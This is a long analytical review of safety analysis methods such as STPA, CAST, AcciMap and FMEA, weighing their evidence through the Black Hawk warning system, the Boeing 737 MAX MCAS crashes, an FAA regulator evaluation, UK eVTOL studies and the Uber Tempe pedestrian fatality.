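*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) compares the four methods for an automatic emergency brake, which detects objects ahead, warns the driver and then brakes. (In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each part of a design.) The paper judges the methods with a framework normally used to predict whether people will adopt a new technology, and discusses how to combine them. This helps an engineer choose a method, but it does not show which one finds the most real hazards. *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019) rates methods on systemic, theoretical,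 methodological and practical criteria, using the fatal 2018 collision between an Uber test car and a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. It recommends AcciMap for road investigations, but it does not show which method finds the most hazards either.

The best-documented comparison concerns the UH-60MU, a version of the US Army's Black Hawk helicopter. In *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft*, Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues (2016) applied STPA to the system that shows warnings and cautions to the crew, and compared the results with a conventional safety assessment by others. Because the helicopter has more than 200 such messages, they limited the analysis to the electrical and flight control systems. They identified 126 unsafe control actions, 68 of them between the crew and the cockpit interface, and wrote causal scenarios for each. They reported that these covered every hazard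 the conventional assessment listed for the two systems, and many that it did not.

One of the additions concerns ice on the rotor blades. The conventional assessment noted that chafing could stop the auxiliary power unit from starting, which would leave too little electricity to de-ice the blades if a main generator had also failed. The STPA team added a case in which the unit works, but the crew acknowledges a generator failure early in the flight, when de-icing isn't needed, and forgets to switch on the auxiliary generator when they later fly into icing conditions. In another case, the helicopter is running on batteries alone, and the manuals call for disconnecting unnecessary equipment but don't specify which equipment to turn off first or how much power each item draws.

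Anyone can confirm the battery finding in the manual, and the icing scenario is plausible. But the paper does not report how many of the 126 entries led to a design change or turned up in testing. Many are generic, such as the display failing to show an electrical caution, which applies to any warning system. So 126 measures how finely the analysts divided the problem, and Abrecht and colleagues say a one-to-one comparison is impossible because the two analyses work at different levels.

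The difference in level also makes the claim of full coverage easier to satisfy. The conventional assessment lists particular parts, including piston nuts, whose failure could cause the crew to lose control of the aircraft. The paper responds that STPA identifies hardware failures too, but a scenario that allows for a hardware failure is less specific than an instruction to inspect a particular nut. Five of the paper's six authors were at MIT, and one of the six was Leveson.

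Testing whether the extra findings are real requires a system with known flaws and analysts who have not been told about them. MIT's list of STAMP research summarises a 2022 study of this kind by Faisal Jamal, Kamran Arif, Arooba Arooj and John Thomas. Separate expert teams applied HAZOP and STPA to a real system whose flaws had already caused costly incidents, and neither team knew about the flaws. The STPA team recommended changes that would have prevented the incidents, and the HAZOP team missed them. This is stronger evidence than the helicopter study, but it covers only one system, and because the teams were separate, the result could reflect better analysts rather than a better method. The same list describes trials at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2021, in which staff who had just learned STPA found real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. Thomas,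 who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, co-wrote both studies.

Researchers who did not help develop STPA have been less enthusiastic about it. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same collision avoidance system for cars and got similar results (*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, 2017).

An engineer who already has a failure-based analysis can reasonably expect STPA to add causes that involve people and software, but no one knows how many. None of this shows that STPA would do better than a good FRAM or AcciMap study.

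### Would a second team find the same things?

If two competent teams get different results from the same method, a count of either team's findings means little. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol, two made with AcciMap and two with STAMP. The two STAMP analyses shared 65 percent of their causal factors, and the two AcciMap analyses shared 38 percent. The overlap between the methods was 8 percent. This could mean that the methods complement each other or that at least one is unreliable, and four analyses are too few to tell. The STAMP recommendations covered a wider range of levels, while the AcciMap recommendations tended to address the system as a whole.

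*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) describes a more controlled experiment. Thirty safety and human factors practitioners analysed the Tempe collision with AcciMap, CAST and a newer method called AcciNet, then repeated the analyses four weeks later. The researchers scored agreement on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect match) and treated 0.8 as strong.

| | AcciMap | CAST | AcciNet |
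| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with one's own earlier analysis | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Agreement between different analysts | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

The links, or arrows, in the AcciMaps were the weakest part. On average, 36 percent of the links that analysts drew in the second session matched links they had drawn a month before, and the typical match between different analysts was 27 percent. This is a problem for AcciMap because the links turn a list of factors into an explanation. The paper also describes an earlier healthcare study in which three teams drew 15, 31 and 21 links.

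Analysts agreed with each other more when using CAST than when using AcciMap, but the study made agreement easier for CAST users. The researchers gave everyone the contributing factors in advance, 37 for AcciMap and only 17 for CAST, and also gave CAST users a finished control structure. In a real investigation, analysts would have to draw their own, and agreement would presumably fall. However, most participants were new to the methods and had an hour for each analysis, so experienced investigators might do better.

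These tests covered accident analysis, where analysts already know what happened. For hazard analysis, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues tested STPA and two other methods in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* and found weak to moderate reliability for all three. Even when two teams agree, they can both miss the same hazard. Researchers seldom validate the hazard analyses they publish, and practitioners who want to validate theirs have little guidance. Until that changes, it seems wiser to have a second team repeat the analysis than to trust one team's list because it is long.

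### What an analysis costs

A second team costs money, and STPA already produces a lot of documentation. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) works through a small system with 20 control actions. Each control action can be unsafe in four ways, which gives up to 80 unsafe control actions, and each of those can have four types of scenario, which gives up to 320 scenarios. The paper calls this growth exponential, but doubling the number of control actions only doubles the number of scenarios. Even so, someone has to write up to 320 scenarios, keep them up to date and decide which to deal with first.

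Opinions differ on how much effort STPA takes. Leveson and Thomas hold that it takes less time and money than the older methods. In *Hazard Analysis Using STPA* (2014), Sulaman and colleagues judged the effort moderate. In *Improving System Safety in Aviation* (2025), Martins, da Silva and colleagues say that STPA is time-consuming and requires extensive expertise and costly training. These are judgements rather than measured hours for teams doing the same job by different methods, so they don't show which method finds the most for a given budget. In the helicopter study, a team of six ran short of resources after two subsystems.

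Language models can do some of the drafting. Raeisdanaei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the control diagram for the STPA handbook's aircraft wheel brake and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Reviewers familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions correct and useful, 6 correct but useless and 5 wrong, a clear improvement on earlier studies, in which about half or fewer of the outputs were correct. They also rated 49 of the scenarios correct and useful, but 22 of those were about hazards from the handbook's other examples, which the prompt had included. One described a satellite communication error that prevents the collection of scientific data, which is irrelevant to a wheel brake. The handbook is also public, so the model may have seen the example in training. Martins and colleagues trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to extract losses, hazards and constraints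 from documents that describe how a planned system will operate. About 80 percent of what it extracted was right, and it found about 81 percent of what it should have, though AI had generated 99 of the 134 documents in the dataset. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably draft better, but an engineer still has to check that each scenario applies to the system being analyzed.

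## What have these methods found in aviation automation?

The best-known recent accidents involving aviation automation are the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. A Lion Air flight crashed into the sea off Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. In both cases, a flight control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

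### One sensor and an expected response

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Boeing added MCAS to counter this in manual flight with the flaps up. When the angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing) grew too large, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

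A pilot could stop MCAS by pressing the trim switches on the control wheel, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot let go if the sensor reading was still high. If the sensor was stuck on a false high value, this cycle could repeat indefinitely. The Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than twenty times.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't. Its engineers expected the crew to notice within seconds that the stabiliser was moving by itself, correct it, and cut the power to the trim motor, following an existing 737 checklist. Boeing therefore rated the failure "major" in normal flight, two steps below "catastrophic", a rating that allows a function to depend on a single sensor. The NTSB pointed out in 2019 that the simulator tests behind the rating had moved the stabiliser without reproducing the false sensor reading that would cause the movement. On the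 accident flights, that reading also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had several problems to diagnose at once.

Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and nothing in the cockpit showed that it was active. According to *EASA Part 21J Safety Management System Workshop Task Boeing 737 MAX Groundings* (2024), case notes from the aviation training company Sassofia, Boeing did not consider new alerts because it was focused on limiting costs and changes from earlier models.

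The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew showed that the response Boeing expected was possible. They met the same fault on the same aircraft, cut the power to the stabiliser motor and completed the flight, with a third pilot in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and also cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They appear to have switched the power back on, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

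A component did fail, as at Columbia, but Boeing had considered the failure survivable because of what it assumed about the crew. *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?* (Hampton and Daniels, 2021) recounts that regulators grounded the aircraft in March 2019 and that the US approved its return after 20 months. One change to MCAS concerns the sensors, which it now compares. The other two limit its control of the aircraft, so that it acts only once each time the angle becomes too large and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the column.

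### Four limits in the guidance

Most makers of civil aircraft follow two recommended practices from the standards body SAE International. ARP4754 covers how to develop an aircraft and its systems, and ARP4761 covers how to assess their safety. Lopes Rose, in *Limitations of Commercial Aviation Safety Assessment Standards* (2024), an MIT thesis supervised by Leveson, applied CAST to the two accidents to find out why this guidance had not led anyone to the problem. The thesis identifies four limits:

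- The guidance does little to integrate human factors with safety assessment. On the MAX, the severity rating depended on a judgement about how pilots behave.
- It gives little help in identifying assumptions. "The crew will respond within seconds" needed to be written down as a claim that somebody could test.
- It has a limited ability to capture causes that involve no failure. MCAS restarted after every correction because Boeing had designed it to.
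- It has a limited ability to deal with causes that do not run in a straight line.

The last limit is that a fault tree has no natural way to represent circular dependence, and the MAX is a fairly clear example. The severity rating depended on how well the crew would respond, which depended on what the cockpit showed them. What the cockpit needed to show depended in turn on how severe the engineers thought the failure was. An optimistic guess at any of these steps would therefore lead to conclusions that seemed to support it.

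Lopes Rose then applied STPA to the same systems and concluded that it helped with all four limits. It helped check the assumed human response, revealed new assumptions, covered the safety of intended behaviour and made circular causes easier to follow.

Hindsight could explain a good part of this result. The thesis derived the four limits from the accidents and then tried STPA on the systems that had crashed. An analyst who knows that a false reading brought down two aircraft will include false readings. But "MCAS moves the nose down when the angle of attack is normal" is a routine STPA entry that takes no hindsight to write, and Boeing's engineers had already identified that hazard with conventional methods. They needed to question the crew's response more, and STPA would have made them explain why a pilot might *not* cut the power. A team working in 2015 could still have answered that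 the checklist covered it and moved on. A simulator session with all the alarms sounding would have tested that answer much better, and STPA can prompt such a session but can't replace it.

Some evidence suggests that hindsight isn't the whole explanation. In workshop slides with the same title as the thesis, Rose (2024) notes that government agencies, academics and the standards community knew about the weaknesses before the accidents. This makes the four limits more credible as general criticisms, but it doesn't show that an STPA team would have found this particular flaw. An analysis completed before the event it describes would be stronger evidence.

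### The regulators' evaluation

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), includes such an analysis of software that protects against an engine stuck at high thrust. If an engine sticks while the crew is abandoning a takeoff, the aircraft may run off the runway, so the software shuts the engine down. The obvious danger is that the software might shut down an engine in flight.

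In 2014 Rolls-Royce presented an STPA of such a protection system, which had already been through the standard assessments and two years of flight testing. The analysis found a single cause that could defeat the system's safeguards and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour, and it led to several late design changes. Other aircraft entered service with systems that had the same purpose but had been certified without STPA. vanHoudt and Thomas report in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation* that one of these systems shut down both engines of an aircraft in 2016, causing only delays. In 2018 another aircraft lost both engines and was stuck on the runway after landing. Mechanics could not find the problem because no component had failed. The flaws matched those that STPA had identified, and the fixes after the second event included a software change and new procedures.

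The slides show how an analyst finds such a flaw. Suppose the unsafe control action is that the software shuts down an engine in flight. To do this, the software must wrongly register that the aircraft is on the ground and that the engine is stuck. It registers a stuck engine when measured thrust is high and commanded thrust is low, so the analyst asks how those two readings could occur together without a failure. A pilot who pulls the thrust levers back sharply could presumably produce them, because an engine takes a few seconds to slow down. One of the three catastrophic flaws that vanHoudt and Thomas list is of this kind. If the pilot moves the levers faster than usual in certain conditions, three systems interact and shut down both engines without any failure.

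This is much better evidence than the thesis, because the analysis came before the events. Two of the predicted problems later occurred in service, which shows that some of the findings were real, but we can infer little from them about how many of the others were. The two events also involved equivalent systems rather than the one Rolls-Royce had analysed.

The main part of the FAA project was meant to let regulators judge STPA for themselves. About 20 experts took part from the FAA, the European regulator EASA, the Brazilian regulator ANAC, the UN's civil aviation organisation ICAO, and NASA. More than 80 percent had worked in certification and safety assessment. Before reviewing STPA, early participants wrote down the questions an evaluation should answer. The group then took a short course and applied STPA to real aircraft systems that had already passed the standard process. A separate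 team collected records of what had gone wrong with those systems in service, which the participants saw only after finishing their analysis. They then compared their findings, the original assessments' conclusions, and the actual events.

Thomas and Van Houdt report that the participants found safety-critical flaws that professional teams using the standard methods had missed. They also report wide agreement that STPA was better at exposing assumptions about pilots and software. The participants recommended pilot projects, guidance and training, and some wanted regulators to start requiring STPA.

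Withholding the service records makes the comparison more convincing than one in which everybody knows the answer. But John Thomas, the first author, also co-wrote the STPA handbook. He had presented results on the engine protection system in 2023, so an instructor may have known where to look even if the participants did not. The report also relies heavily on participants' survey responses. No second group of regulators spent the same hours analysing the same systems with a fault tree, so some of the benefit could have come from taking a fresh look.

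In the survey vanHoudt and Thomas report, 69 percent of participants said STPA would catch the 737 MAX's automation and human factors problems more reliably than current practice, 6 percent said it would not, and 25 percent did not answer. Those percentages fit a group of sixteen, with eleven in favour, one against and four blank. Some participants had missed part of the discussion of the accidents, which may explain the blanks. The agreement of eleven experienced regulators is some evidence for STPA, but they all already knew how the MAX had crashed.

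The report lists other limits. The participants spoke for themselves, not for their agencies, and nobody used STPA in a full certification project. Success also depends on an experienced facilitator, and the FAA has few staff who could judge the quality of an applicant's analysis.

One of the participants' complaints concerns certification rather than STPA's technical merits. If a manufacturer tries a new method and reports the new problems it finds, certification may take longer and the regulator may ask questions that a competitor using the old method never faces. The manufacturer therefore has a reason to keep the results to itself. This makes published success stories hard to interpret, because no one knows how many companies have used STPA or what they found.

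### Beside the conventional process

The two SAE practices, now ARP4754B and ARP4761A, remain the usual route to certification. Engineers list what each system does, consider how each function could fail, and rate the effects from minor to catastrophic. The rating determines how improbable the failure must be and how rigorously they must develop the software. They then use fault trees and similar analyses to check whether the design meets the probability target.

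A draft SAE document, AIR6913, would explain how to use STPA alongside this process. Thomas's *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* quotes the draft, which describes STPA as a "supplemental lens", with STPA and existing practices supporting each other. A manufacturer would so still produce the ratings, probabilities and fault trees, and would also use STPA to question the assumptions behind them and to add requirements.

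The MAX is an example of how that could work. The conventional assessment rated unintended MCAS activation as major, on the assumption that the crew would respond. STPA analysts could have written out the circumstances in which the crew would not. If a simulator test had then confirmed that one of these was realistic, the assessors would have raised the rating to catastrophic. Under the conventional framework, that rating would have forced Boeing to use both sensors, because certification rules do not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe.

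The arrangement is weaker when nothing has failed. The fast thrust levers have no failure rate to put into a fault tree, and an assessor could reasonably ask which target the scenario should meet. Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge that regulators still need to define how far an STPA can satisfy existing requirements. One participant suggested using STPA as a complement on large airliners and perhaps more fully on smaller, lower-risk aircraft. There is a precedent for going further in security, where Embraer proposed STPA as an alternative way to comply with an aircraft cybersecurity standard. Thomas and Van Houdt list the proposal as accepted.

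AIR6913 had not passed its ballot by March 2025. The SAE committee voting on it, which also writes the two main practices, has 114 voting members. Eighty of them voted, and 48 approved the document. That was 60 percent, twelve votes short of the required 75 percent. All 32 members who voted against it proposed wording they could accept, so the dispute may be more about the text than about whether STPA belongs in aviation.

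SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), known as J3307, sets out the terms, steps and deliverables that an STPA must have. It follows SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), or J3187, which only recommended how to apply the method. Analysts often adapt the method, as McCafferty and Bumgardner did, so J3307 gives an airline or a defence ministry that requires STPA in a contract a way to check whether the supplier has done one. But the standard states only that manufacturers "may" use it when addressing regulatory requirements. It does not oblige an aviation regulator to accept the result, and it doesn't cover how the result fits with ARP4761A, which is the subject of the unfinished AIR6913.

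### Electric aircraft and the long list

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) first used STPA officially in a study of electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft (eVTOLs), small battery-powered aircraft that several companies want to operate as air taxis. The University of Warwick carried out the 18-month study, which the CAA released in August 2025 (Dharma, 2025). The researchers began with real helicopter traffic at the British Grand Prix at Silverstone, then considered electric aircraft on an equivalent route from London (CAA, *STPA-based Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations*).

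Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, assumed a pilot on board and no autonomous flight, and they did not look inside the aircraft. Their results therefore concern the organisations around the aircraft far more than its automation. They drew five control structures, running from regulatory preparation to landing, and worked through them with regulators, air traffic controllers, operators, manufacturers and pilots. The numbers grew and shrank as follows:

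| Stage | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Unsafe control actions | 317 |
| High-priority unsafe control actions | 110 |
| Causes found for those 110 | 377 |
| Requirements to deal with the causes | 432 |
| Distinct high-priority requirements | 124 |
| Requirements that current rules, policies and procedures do not cover | 56 |

One of the better findings concerned a controller at NATS, the air traffic service, who might clear an eVTOL to continue while another aircraft has strayed from its flight plan. The control structure had no link to inform the controller of the deviation, so the analysts asked for a system that detects it and raises an alert. Others of the 56 gaps are closer to ordinary management advice, such as periodic performance reviews for the team that issues notices to pilots. The CAA counted 27 gaps that also apply to helicopters flying today, which is perhaps the most immediately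 useful result.

The reduction from 317 to 110 is meant to address the complaint that STPA produces long, unranked lists. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (El Badaoui, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives each unsafe control action two main scores.

The first score multiplies the severity of the loss by a number for the controller's place in the hierarchy. Stakeholders divided five kinds of loss into four grades each and ranked the twenty grades from 1, a minor degradation of the mission, to 20, total loss of life. The controller's number runs from 6 for the regulator down to 1 for the pilot, because a regulator's mistake can affect everybody below. If an aerodrome keeps an eVTOL waiting in the air until its battery runs out, the severity is 20 and the aerodrome's number is 3, so the score is 60.

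For the second score, experts rate the action on disruption, criticality, how hard it is to detect, effects on others, and likelihood. A computer adds up the ratings and ranks the actions, then repeats the ranking 1,000 times with each rating changed at random by up to 10 percent. An action's final expert score is its average rank plus a penalty if the rank varied a lot, so a low score means high urgency. The two scores together place the action on a five-by-five grid, and the analysts continued with the actions in the two most urgent bands.

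Four of the worked examples show what the formula does:

| Unsafe control action | Severity × controller | Expert score (lower is more urgent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator announces an airspace restriction too late | 20 × 6 = 120 | 59 |
| Air traffic control clears an aircraft into a conflict | 20 × 5 = 100 | 30 |
| Regulator issues an authorisation too late, delaying flights | 12 × 6 = 72 | 209 |
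| Pilot asks to land too late at a busy aerodrome in poor visibility | 20 × 1 = 20 | 59 |

The experts gave the late airspace restriction and the late landing request identical ratings, and either could kill everyone on board. The other axis gives each controller a single number, so the restriction scores six times as high there only because a regulator issues it. A late authorisation, which costs money and annoys customers, also scores higher than the landing request on that axis, although the experts' ratings lower its overall ranking. El Badaoui and colleagues acknowledge that one number per controller may not reflect the real influence of each action, and suggest scoring actions separately.

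Their claim that the random trials reduce subjectivity is less convincing. Changing a rating by 10 percent is a useful test of whether a ranking is fragile, but it does not correct a wrong rating. Two of their experts ranked the same pair of actions in opposite orders, and randomly varying either expert's answers cannot show which expert was right.

The likelihood rating also brings back a rough estimate of probability, which STPA deliberately leaves out. An action scores 1 if existing regulations do not address it and it is likely to happen, and 0 if they do address it and it is unlikely. This treats regulation as a fair guide to how rare an action is, but the MAX was a certified aircraft, and US rules already called for roughly the protection that the Learjet at Columbia lacked.

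The severity score, by contrast, would have helped with the MAX. El Badaoui and colleagues assess severity before any mitigation, so analysts could not have given MCAS a lower score by assuming the crew would step in. Unintended activation would have scored 20. However, the expert rating for detectability might still have relied on that optimistic assumption, and MCAS, as software at the bottom of the hierarchy, would have had a low controller number.

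Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues (2025) also rank the requirements in *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements*. Merging duplicates cut the 432 requirements to 202 before the final selection. The type of remedy counts for 40 percent of the score. Designs that remove the cause score highest, and training or signs score lowest. Whether existing regulations already cover the requirement counts for 30 percent, and cost and time count for 15 percent each. The team then multiplies this score by the priority of the unsafe control action that the requirement addresses. Favouring cheap, quick remedies is sensible for deciding what to do first, but a requirement can rank low because its remedy is expensive rather than because it is unimportant.

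The ranking gives the CAA a starting point, and the people involved found it useful for discussion. Its main drawback is that the team set aside 207 unsafe control actions before anyone had worked out what might cause them. In the engine protection system, the danger became clear only when somebody asked how the two readings could occur together, and an analyst who ranks the actions before asking that question may never get to it. Elizebeth and colleagues leave the lower-priority findings for future work. It will be hard to tell whether the team chose the right 110 to examine until these aircraft have been flying passengers for some time.

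## What have they found on roads, on railways and at sea?

Car makers test automated driving among people who never agreed to take part. In one of the best-documented cases, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018.

### Six seconds in Tempe

Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system. It was travelling at about 44 mph on a mapped test route, with a human operator in the driver's seat. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

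| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
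| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, but this need not have been fatal, because it tracked her until the crash. The software predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. A single position gives no speed, so the software repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new, stationary object. When it kept her in the vehicle or bicycle class long enough to build up a track, it used the goal for that class and predicted that she would move along the lane instead of across it.

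At 1.5 seconds before impact the software planned to steer around her, but at 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. It then delayed emergency braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to, because a false alarm could make the car brake violently when there was no danger. The operator was supposed to take over if the danger was real, but no alert marked the start of that second. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. By then 0.2 seconds remained, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

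Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the software registered the emergency. A car braking at Uber's limit needs about 27 metres to stop from 43 mph. Police tests found that this car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which shortens the stopping distance to about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

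The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's crossing with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

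### The operator, the company and the state

With the Volvo's automatic braking off and Uber's held back, the operator was the last safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and gave her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

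It also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a machine closely because it seldom fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. The company then gave both jobs to one person with a simplified tablet, which let it run more cars.

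Uber had a camera pointing at each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Nobody had reported this operator, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked her recordings. Uber had no safety division. The head of operations was also the safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

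The company trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, but its software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. Operators practised on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which simulated jaywalkers, and several told investigators that they routinely encountered real ones.

Arizona required no application to test a car with a person inside, so Uber did not have to explain how it would keep operators attentive. Federal regulators invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but did not require or evaluate them. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* reports that many of them lacked meaningful safety or technical information. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash.

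A CAST analyst would sort these facts by controller. The beliefs given here for the operator and the state are inferences.

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Process model | Missing feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving software | Does not brake for a person crossing ahead | The object is standing still or following the next lane | The object's earlier positions |
| Operator | Does not take over in time | The car is coping | Her own view of the road, and an alert when braking is held back |
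| Uber's managers | Remove the second operator | One person with a tablet can do both jobs | Regular review of the recordings |
| Arizona | Allows testing without reviewing a safety plan | A person in the car is safeguard enough | An application that sets out the risks |

The problems in the first two rows made each other worse. The software left the emergency to the operator without alerting her, while she presumably relied on the software to handle the driving. Fixing either problem could have saved Herzberg, but only the lower two rows explain why nobody had fixed them.

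### What an AcciMap added

The official report already covers levels from the software up to the federal regulator, so a systemic analysis had less to add than if the report had stopped at the driver. *Models and methods for collision analysis* includes an AcciMap of the crash that lists 19 actors, 39 decisions, actions and events, and 21 possible recommendations.

The AcciMap paper's most useful additions to the NTSB's findings are at the top and bottom of its map. At the top, it explains why Uber was testing in Arizona. California had revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars in a dispute over permits, and Arizona's governor then encouraged the company to test there, probably in the hope of economic growth. This is the kind of pressure Rasmussen described, and the NTSB's findings don't include it. At the bottom, the paper includes the brick pattern on the central reservation, which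 looked like a path to the place where Herzberg crossed, and suggests fencing off such places. The NTSB recorded the pattern, and that the city later replaced it with rocks, but made no recommendation about it.

The paper came out before the NTSB's final report and relied on a preliminary report and news stories. It describes the road as unlit and recommends better lighting, but police found five of the six nearby street lights working. It also omits the discarded positions and the one-second wait, the two most important facts about the software. An AcciMap can prompt an analyst to ask about governors and city planners, but the analyst depends on someone else to analyse the software.

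The paper's preference for AcciMap should also be discounted somewhat. In its assessment, AcciMap covers six of Rasmussen's seven principles of accident causation and FRAM covers three. But AcciMap grew out of the same work as those principles, and the paper itself calls the high score perhaps unsurprising.

### Finding the gap before the crash

Uber's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The car industry covers such cases in ISO 21448, which is separate from ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic malfunctions. ISO 21448 deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Engineers using ISO 21448 classify situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. The difficult part is finding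 the hazardous situations that nobody has thought of yet.

STPA suits this search because an unsafe control action does not require a failure. Suppose a team had analysed Uber's software in 2017 and written down "the software does not brake when a person is about to enter the car's path". The team would then ask how the software could register a moving person as standing still while every sensor worked. Anyone who knew that the software erased an object's earlier positions when it changed the object's class could explain how. The team would then ask what could make the class keep changing, and might reasonably guess a person pushing a bicycle, a pram or a shopping trolley.

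That answer is most of a test scenario. The loss scenario supplies the conditions, and the safety constraint supplies the pass mark:

- **Conditions:** A dummy pushes a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from a crosswalk, as the car approaches at 45 mph.
- **Pass mark:** The car stops before it reaches the dummy.

After the crash, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran nearly the same test on a closed course with a standard Volvo of the same model. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

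Driving more miles was a poor substitute for safety analysis. Uber's cars had already covered the route about 50,000 times, and their operators had encountered many jaywalkers, but no one had corrected the flaw.

The number of scenarios grows quickly. Volvo's 20 simulations varied only Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Combining these with four levels of light and five things for her to push would require 400 simulations. STPA helps analysts decide what to vary first. If the suspected cause is a changing classification, what the person is pushing probably matters more than a small difference in walking speed. The cause also determines what kind of test will work. Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it could not have exposed a classification problem however many variations Volvo ran.

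After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, to account for possible jaywalking, and to brake without the one-second wait. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that the changes would have prevented this crash, but weaker evidence that they would prevent a different one, such as a collision with a person pushing a pram.

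The University of Warwick, which carried out the eVTOL study, has also applied STPA to the safety drivers of a Level 4 vehicle. Such a vehicle is meant to drive itself without human help in specified conditions, called its operational design domain, but developers often put a safety driver in it during testing. The main command a driver can give is to take over. A driver can fail to take over, take over when the car was about to avoid the danger anyway, take over too late, or hand control back too soon.

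Recognizing that Uber's operator might take over too late leads directly to a requirement that the car alert the operator as soon as it holds back braking. But with 1.2 seconds left before impact, even a prompt alert might not have been enough, so the analyst also has to ask what keeps the operator watching beforehand. Testing that would require someone who has sat through many uneventful hours, because a volunteer who knows that something will happen in the next ten minutes is unlikely to become complacent.

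### A derailment and a grounding

In February 2007, an express from London to Glasgow derailed at Grayrigg in north-west England, and one passenger died. The fastenings on a set of points, the movable rails where tracks join, had come apart. An inspection due five days earlier had not reached those points.

Underwood and Waterson (2014), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, analysed the derailment with AcciMap, STAMP and an older kind of model that explains accidents as gaps in successive defences lining up. They found that all three could treat the railway as a whole system. AcciMap and the older model presented the results more compactly, while STAMP expressed the ideas of systems theory more clearly. They concluded that the older model was still usable. *Models and methods for collision analysis* counts this study among those that support AcciMap, which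 seems to overstate its support.

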